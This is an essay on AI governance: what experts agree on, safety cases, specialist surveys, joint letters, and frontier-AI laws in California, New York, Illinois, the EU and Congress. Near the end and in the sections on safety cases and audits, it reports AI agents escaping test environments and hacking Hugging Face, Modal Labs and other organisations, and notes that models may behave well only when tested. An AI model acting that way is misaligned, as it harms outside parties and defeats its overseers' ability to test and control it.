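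The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit nuclear weapons, including through two agreements on missiles in 1972. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American community of experts with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control. This community consisted of several factions that shared some common ground against other schools of thought. Experts can therefore influence policy without agreeing on everything, though in this case it took a long time.

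### Climate change and the limits of consensus

Climate change is the better comparison for scientific agreement. In *On the Value of “Consensus”*, Pielke (2006), a science policy researcher at the University of Colorado, said he accepted the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) but did not think they settled what to do. He wrote that the important questions were which actions to take, when, who should take them, what they would cost and who would bear that cost.

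One of Pielke's examples is a 2001 IPCC finding that greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The panel used "likely" to mean a probability of roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths. Pielke did not know whether someone who put the probability lower counted as a sceptic, and he reports that contributors to the panel gave him different answers. In 2021 the panel called human influence on warming "unequivocal", but governments still argue about who should cut emissions and who should pay.

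Fear of rivals mattered here too. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators could support it whatever they thought of the science.

Agreement on the facts about climate change still helped bring nearly every country into the Paris Agreement of 2015, though each country chooses its own target. The Bletchley Declaration on AI left governments similar freedom by referring to their "respective risk-based policies". AI experts are much further from agreement than climate scientists were in 2006, and nobody can check their estimates of catastrophe against measurements.

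Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007) argues that science can settle a policy question when people share values and there is little uncertainty. He asks readers to imagine a group of people who learn that a tornado is approaching. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) retells the example with a building whose basement is fairly safe. Everyone wants to survive, so information about the tornado's path more or less decides what they should do. No scientific finding would end a debate about abortion, because people disagree about values.

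Extinction from AI seems more like the tornado, since almost everybody wants to survive. But people facing a tornado also agree that the basement is safer. With AI, some think a strict regulator is the safe choice, while others think staying well ahead of China is safer. This uncertainty would divide people even if they wanted the same thing, and they also disagree about how much freedom or economic growth to give up for safety.

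Pielke objects to what he calls the linear model, the belief that people must agree on the science before they can agree on policy and act. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* explains that this model holds only in rare cases, where there are few options and people broadly share values. An American Scientist review of Pielke's book adds that more knowledge can increase uncertainty, and that people can agree on how to resolve a conflict of values without any new science.

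Lawmakers may not need to wait for experts to agree on the odds of catastrophe before passing a good law. In 2006, two environmental writers quoted by Pielke thought people were spending too much time on whether humans caused global warming, and proposed a law to prepare for it whatever the cause. Similarly, the *AI 2027* forecasters and the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology jointly supported transparency and independent audits.

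### What experts would have to share

Scientists have sometimes had a large effect on international policy, as they did in protecting the ozone layer. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, calls such a group an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

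- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about how policies would affect it;
- standards for judging whether a claim is true;
- a common policy project.

The scientists who warn about AI largely share the first of these, since they want to prevent a catastrophe. They share the others much less, since they disagree about which dangers to fear most and what counts as good evidence of progress. The four signatories of the extinction statement who met at Brookings in 2023 had no common policy project either.

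Haas writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics usually decides the issue more than technical merit does. Even a united group of experts has limited influence, because governments remain constrained by power at home and abroad. But officials often turn to experts after a crisis, when they are least certain of their own interests. A serious AI accident might therefore give experts more influence than joint statements do, provided they agreed on what to recommend.

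The theory of epistemic communities rests on limited evidence. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) finds that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists. The theory is better at explaining why AI experts have had trouble directing policy than at predicting whether they will succeed.

### Do people who fear AI want stricter rules?

A telephone survey of 1,506 people, conducted for the German federal government in June 2023, gives some direct evidence of how beliefs about AI relate to support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others.

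About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable explained only 0.4% of the variation in that answer. The model's figures imply that about 91% of the most fearful people wanted legal requirements, compared with 88% of the least fearful. Whether people saw AI mainly as a risk or as an opportunity also explained almost none of the variation, while voting intention explained 13.4%.

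Fear mattered far more to people's views on how strict the rules should be. It explained 87.7% of the variation in whether people thought the planned EU rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough. Of the most fearful, 48% wanted stricter rules, compared with 17% of the least fearful.

One reason for the contrast is that when nine out of ten people give the same answer, there is little variation left to explain. The result also shows that people who want AI regulation can want very different laws, so a lawmaker learns little from a poll in which 90% of the public wants regulation.

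About 77% of the survey's respondents had not heard of the EU rules, so their opinions of them may reflect a general mood. The researchers also decided in advance which kinds of answer could influence which others, and the percentages depend on that choice. German voters are also not a guide to politicians elsewhere. American local officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI but still wanted different policies.

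### Rules for people who disagree

Pielke thought climate policies should be robust to the whole range of expert opinion, so that they still made sense if the majority turned out to be wrong. For AI, one way to attempt this is to require a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Regulators of nuclear power and railways already use safety cases. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough.

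The developer first states an objective, such as keeping the risk below some level. It then breaks this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, for example test results or reports from outsiders who tried to make the model do harm. It also says where the argument applies, since a model that is safe behind the company's own filters might not be safe if anyone could download it. A reviewer looks for gaps, and a regulator or the company's leaders decide whether to go ahead. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

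A fixed rule, such as a duty to run a particular test, requires officials to know in advance which test will be adequate. If they choose badly, they may lock in a poor method. With a safety case, the developer chooses the method and has to defend it. People who think a model is harmless can expect the case to be easy to make, and people who think it is dangerous can expect it to fail, so both may accept the procedure without first agreeing about the model. If they then disagree about the result, they can at least see which claim they dispute.

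Buhl and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer might use:

- The model is not capable of causing serious harm.
- Safeguards would stop it from doing so.
- It reliably does not behave harmfully, even though it could.
- Other AI systems have verified that it is safe.

Only the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm has fairly established methods behind it, and that argument stops working as models improve. For example, a developer could not credibly have claimed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were incapable of hacking. The other arguments are harder to support, partly because a model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

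There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases make industries safer. Most people who work with them think they do, but critics say they give a false sense of security because a good one is very hard to write or check. Safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. Checking them also takes expertise, so Ball's doubts about government capacity apply here too. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could start by collecting safety cases, without any power to block a release, and learn from them.

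Even a competent regulator would have to decide how safe a model must be. Buhl and colleagues illustrate one possible standard, under which a model is unacceptable if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model that precisely, so a regulator who insisted on proof that a model met this standard would in effect ban it. A vague standard, such as "no unacceptable risk", could let almost anything through. People who disagree about AI could all accept safety cases and then have much the same argument about where to set the standard.

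## Which rules specialists agree on

Lawmakers deciding whether to require an audit or a licence can learn more from surveys about particular measures, and from proposals that specialists have signed together, than from estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Both the surveys and the proposals show wide agreement that AI companies should assess how dangerous their models are, let outsiders check, and report accidents. Agreement is weaker on measures that would let someone stop a company from building or releasing a model.

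### Fifty practices

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, ran a detailed survey of this kind between 26 April and 8 May 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists the survey's 50 practices, and respondents marked how far they agreed that "AGI labs" should adopt each one. The term covers companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta.

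The researchers hand-picked the people they invited. They chose sectors first (AI companies, universities and civil society), then organisations, then individuals within them, and finally added some people from elsewhere. They judged expertise mainly by publications and job roles. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied (55%), and about half of those worked at AI companies. The centre's summary, *New Survey*, names the 33 respondents who agreed to be listed, including Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield and Holden Karnofsky. Eleven of the 33 worked at Google DeepMind.

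On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Fifty of the 51 agreed that companies should:

- assess the risks of a powerful model before releasing it;
- test models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people;
- commission third-party audits of models;
- hire outside red teams;
- restrict who can use powerful models and how;
- monitor how people use them;
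- check research for potential harm before publishing it.

Even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed outside audits, the 50 supporters would still make up 54% of everyone invited.

The only practice without majority support was notifying other laboratories before releasing a powerful model. It had 42% support, though many respondents were neutral or unsure and only 13% disagreed. Disagreement was highest, at 16%, over whether companies should avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one, but that question was optional and only 37 people answered it, six of whom disagreed. Of the full 51 respondents, seven disagreed that companies should keep powerful models closed unless they can show that open release is safe, and seven disagreed that companies should treat a significant update like a new model.

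Fewer respondents wanted companies to involve governments before anything had gone wrong. While 96% wanted companies to report accidents and near misses to governments and each other, 78% wanted them to register large training runs with a government and 73% wanted them to notify one before release. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents were unsure which government body should handle registration.

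Company employees were less supportive than academics of notifying governments and pausing dangerous training, but the groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant. In the paper's main comparison, company employees had a higher average score across all the practices, 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics. However, a simple average of the paper's scores for each practice is about 1.4 for both groups, so it is doubtful that company employees really were more supportive.

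The wording also made it easy to agree. For example, 92% thought companies should pause development if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", without having to agree on which capabilities those were. Schuett and colleagues accept that abstract wording probably raised agreement, and call this "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to find practices worth working out in detail. They also left out dates, so some respondents may have meant that companies should adopt the practices immediately, and others when AGI is close.

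### From good practice to legal duty

Schuett and colleagues chose people to survey for their record in AGI safety and governance. People who think AGI is a fantasy are unlikely to have such a record, so the survey cannot show what AI experts in general believe. The researchers admit that they probably favoured people they knew, and suggest that future surveys include specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. The selection problem matters less for openness about safety and outside audits, because Narayanan and Kapoor also support both.

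A more serious problem for lawmakers is that the survey was about what companies should do, not what the law should require. Someone can think every company should hire outside auditors and still oppose a law requiring it, perhaps because nobody has settled what auditors should test.

Some respondents may have wanted a law for the same reason they wanted the practice. At an online workshop during the survey, 21 of the invited specialists discussed obstacles to good practice. One was the collective action problem Hendrycks described, which a law could solve. Another was that antitrust law might stop companies from cooperating. Participants also worried that if a company disclosed a risk, people could later use the disclosure against it in court.

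Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closest to repeating the survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, but they told respondents to assume that the law required each of 27 measures, that companies carried them out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. The respondents were also more varied, and included specialists in elections, discrimination, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

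The specialists rated each measure against four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it, while 70–86% said the same of risk assessments before release and 62–87% of outside audits. When they picked the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included outside audits. Sharing safety cases with a regulator scored relatively low, and 7% thought nobody yet knew how to do it reliably.

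These results should be read with some caution. Only 76 of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and 8% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited. Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. He and his colleagues also warn that a high effectiveness rating is not an endorsement, because an expert may think a measure would work but cost too much. They also assume a competent regulator, so they don't address the main worry of critics such as Ball.

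The 2023 respondents therefore endorsed practices without considering a law, and the 2024 respondents were asked to imagine a law that they did not necessarily support. But respondents rated risk assessments, outside audits and incident reports very highly both times, even though the second survey used different questions and a broader group of experts. Most specialists in this field would probably support some legal duty of this kind if they trusted whoever enforced it.

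### AI experts outside the safety field

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed a much broader group. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 1,013 experts living in the United States, who answered between August and October 2024. Pew found them among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, on subjects from technical research to business and ethics. Of these experts, 56% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and fewer worried that it would go too far. About six in ten of the 5,410 other American adults Pew surveyed also worried that the government would not go far enough.

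Most of the experts (56%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Even if all of that 15% also feared weak regulation, at least 41% of the experts feared it without being mainly concerned about AI, so the people who want more regulation are not just pessimists.

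*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report, adds that 21% of the experts were unsure whether to worry more about too much regulation or too little. That leaves fewer than a quarter who worried more about too much regulation. Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little.

Pew's question, like the German survey's question about legal requirements, did not mention any particular rule, so the answers do not show which rules people want. Pew's results also represent only the experts who replied, and they replied before Donald Trump won the 2024 election and dropped Biden's approach.

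In that chapter, McClain and colleagues also report that 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Experts at universities and private firms had similar opinions of the government, but 60% of those at universities distrusted the companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms.

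Distrust of both companies and governments may help explain why outside audits are so popular with specialists. An auditor lets people rely less on a company's word without giving an official the power to approve every model, although somebody still has to check the auditors.

### What specialists have asked for together

Joint proposals are clearer evidence of support for laws, because their signatories often ask for laws outright, but the proposals leave out everyone who chose not to sign. In May 2024, 25 researchers from several countries, including China, published the most detailed one, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science*. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) call it a "consensus paper", but the consensus was among those 25. They also admit that researchers lack a consensus about how the extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

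They wanted regulators to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and make developers register key information about frontier systems. Outside auditors would get deep access to a model from the start of its development. Developers would have to make a safety case, and would be legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They also asked governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to be ready to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared.

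Bengio and colleagues also tried to make their plan acceptable to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. A sceptic who thinks AI will never reach the milestones could accept such rules, expecting them never to take effect. The plan's weak point is the test for each milestone, since Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

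The plan would need far more public money. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Russell, one of the paper's 25 authors, said the paper called for strict government regulation rather than voluntary codes written by industry.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, made more modest recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts for it after vetoing an AI safety bill. The group's leaders, who included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, recommended that developers publish information about their safety practices, that outside researchers get legal protection when they test models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents. They summed up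 their approach as "trust but verify" and did not endorse any bill.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went much further. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama and Biden. The number of signatories later passed 100,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, though all three had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

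Anthropic preferred a law on testing and disclosure. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay alongside a legislative proposal that the company promised to support with substantial funding. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the main duties. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

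The following month, two letters showed how far the industry agreed. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, defended models that anyone can download. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that openness lets many more researchers find flaws.

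Four days later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

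The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt. The think tank IFP responded to the letter by recommending that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities.

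In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call to pace development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Letting evaluators in is the only step a company can take alone. The other two depend on rivals and governments, and President Trump had already rejected the idea of slowing down.

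### Where agreement ends

No survey covers all of these measures. The table ranks them roughly by how widely specialists and companies support them as rules, and the ranking is partly judgment. A dash means the survey had no separate question about the measure.

| Measure | 2023 survey: companies should do it | 2024 survey: would reduce risk if the law required it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of risk assessments | 86% | – |
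| Report accidents and near misses | 96% | 70–91% |
| Assess risks before release | 98% | 70–86% |
| Commission outside audits | 98% | 62–87% |
| Accept legal liability for harm | – | – |
| Obtain a licence | – | – |
| Keep powerful models closed unless shown to be safe | 84% | – |
| Stop when a model proves too dangerous | 92% | 51–78% |
| Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | – | – |

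The high figures near the bottom of the 2023 column are a misleading guide to support for laws. Respondents were considering what a company should decide for itself, and many people who want a company to stop when it sees danger would not let a regulator make that decision. The 2024 figures for stopping, which assume that a third party sets the limit, are lower.

Disclosure and incident reporting have the widest support, mainly because they impose so little burden that they seem worthwhile even to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. Safety reports also help settle disagreements about the risk, since outsiders can learn from them what the models can do. The remaining disagreements are mostly about details, such as which incidents count and who gets to read the reports.

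People disagree about audits mainly over what would work. The 2023 statement was about audits before release, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors involved from the start of development. The Hugging Face attack supports starting earlier, because OpenAI's agents launched it from a test environment, which an audit limited to releases might not have covered. Some experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues pointed out that auditors lack standard methods and may not be independent enough.

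Specialists who want safer models disagree about how liability should apply to developers. Bengio and colleagues expect liability to make developers invest in safety, while Ball would protect certified developers from some lawsuits to encourage them to meet a higher standard. Liability can also work against disclosure, because a company has a reason not to examine its risks too closely if a court can use its own risk report as evidence.

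Licensing divides people who are equally worried about AI. Even supporters such as Hadfield and Bengio did not call for it immediately, and opponents such as Ball doubt that a government agency would use the power well. The disagreement is partly about how officials would behave and partly about values, specifically how much power to give the state to prevent a disaster. In Pew's survey, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, though the two parties distrusted AI companies about equally.

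The dispute over open models is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The letter's signatories defended distillation as common and legitimate. They also feared that a few companies would control AI, while Amodei feared that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than the United States and that people would misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. So the two sides disagree about which danger is greater and whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Many of those involved also have money at stake, including Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

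Estimates of risk matter most for pauses and bans, which would cost far more than a safety report. But they don't fully explain specialists' positions. Hinton and Amodei both think AI might cause a catastrophe, yet Hinton signed the call for a ban and Amodei asked for ways to control the pace of development. They may disagree about whether companies can make superintelligence safe while building it, or whether a ban could hold in every country that matters.

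The superintelligence statement's two conditions for lifting the ban separate facts from values fairly well. Scientists could in principle agree that superintelligence is controllable, although they would first have to agree on what counts as proof. That agreement alone would not lift the ban, because the public might not want to live alongside machines that outperform everyone, however safe they were.

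## What happened when agreement had to become law

Survey respondents can say that AI companies should hire outside auditors without deciding who may be an auditor, what happens when a model fails, or whether a state can require more than the federal government does. Legislators must settle these questions before they vote. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US Congress tried to turn concern about AI into binding rules. Each dispute had people on both sides who thought AI was extremely important but disagreed about what the rule would do.

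### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first major American bill to put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Under the version that both houses passed in August, a developer would have had to:

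- write a safety plan before training the model, publish a redacted copy and follow it;
- be able to shut down every copy under its control;
- withhold the model if releasing it created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

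The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, but nobody would have needed a licence.

Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. In a joint letter with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Elon Musk backed it too, although it would have covered his company xAI. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

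Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill but not AI regulation in general. She feared that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be blamed for what other people did with them, which would hurt universities and small companies. Her objection would still apply if Hinton were right about the danger. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. LeCun also thought the fear of extinction was baseless, so he rejected the reason for the bill as well as its method.

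OpenAI's position is the most awkward to explain. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate to license the most powerful models. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed a state bill that did not require licensing, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. A sincere supporter of federal licensing could hold that view, because state laws may conflict with each other. But Congress was nowhere near passing such a law, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the only strong rule under consideration. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

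Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied to models based on their cost and size, though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he thought it might give the public a false sense of security. These objections could equally support a stricter law that covered more models. Newsom also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an economic reason to be cautious about regulation. Yet he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

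### What the states passed instead

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It followed the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed this bill without the hesitation it had shown over SB 1047.

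New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047, before the veto | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
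|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Hire an outside auditor | Every year | No | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |

SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The law therefore depends mostly on companies caring how the public and the courts judge their published plans.

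In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes as a bill to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models. It includes the outside audits that California and New York had left out. The safety specialists surveyed in 2023 supported audits almost unanimously, but no legislature in the country adopted them until three years later.

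The states kept the measures that let outsiders see what a company is doing and dropped the one that could have kept a model off the market. The surveyed specialists also agreed less about stopping a model than about disclosure. Legislators had another reason to compromise, since a governor had already shown he would veto the stronger version.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

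The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. It had no rules for a model like GPT-4, which people can use for almost anything. Member states proposed such rules in late 2022. After ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament added much fuller ones to its version of the bill in June 2023.

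That November, with the bill nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted developers of general-purpose models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, start-ups that hoped to compete with the American laboratories, lobbied against the rules. The three governments wanted Europe to have a share of an industry they expected to be enormous.

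Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023 by creating two levels of duty. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers do not need permission to release a model.

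These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order changes and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading American developers signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

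The Union meanwhile postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Europe had set out to regulate uses, which Ng and LeCun had wanted governments to do while leaving models alone, but because of the delay it ended up enforcing its rules on models first.

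### Washington against the states

In the United States, the longest fight has been over whether states may write their own AI rules. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The vote to remove the moratorium committed no senator to any rule, so it doesn't show overwhelming support for regulation. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, wanted to protect laws such as Tennessee's, which stops people from imitating a musician's voice with AI. A senator who wanted to license frontier models and one who wanted only to protect singers could both vote for removal.

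President Trump then tried to get by executive order some of what Congress had refused. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted.

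None of these steps was a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argued each time that the administration had no power to override state law. EPIC called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). AP's summary of the framework's requests in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) includes protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, but nothing about catastrophic risk.

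Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, addressed national security. The Standard reports that the order also rejected what it called overly burdensome regulation and ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that the review's terms were unclear and that industry observers doubted its force.

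Federal pressure sometimes worked without a court ruling. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's, requiring public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The article says the bill then died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its own AI law with a weaker one in May while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite objections from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group.

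The association wants one national standard because states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting requirements, which is hardest on small firms. It estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes would follow, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. On the other side, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a June 2026 letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

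In early June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published the most serious attempt at a bargain, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety rules with that freeze, a three-year preemption of state laws. Industry, civil society and labour groups all attacked it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

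The two sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, the largest of these developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. States could not add their own obligations in those three areas, but they could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that campaigns for audits, called this version "the strongest ai safety proposal to date". The act would still have overridden the core of a bill like Fiefia's.

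### Break-ins and warnings

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Neither company had told its agents to attack anyone.

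Some politicians responded at once. Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin was among those who supported the FRONTIER Act when it appeared. She said in a statement published by Rep. Trahan's office that this was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The more dramatic warnings came from inside the companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that improve themselves. Several other current and former employees spoke out that week. Amodei published his call to slow frontier AI development four days after Coxon resigned.

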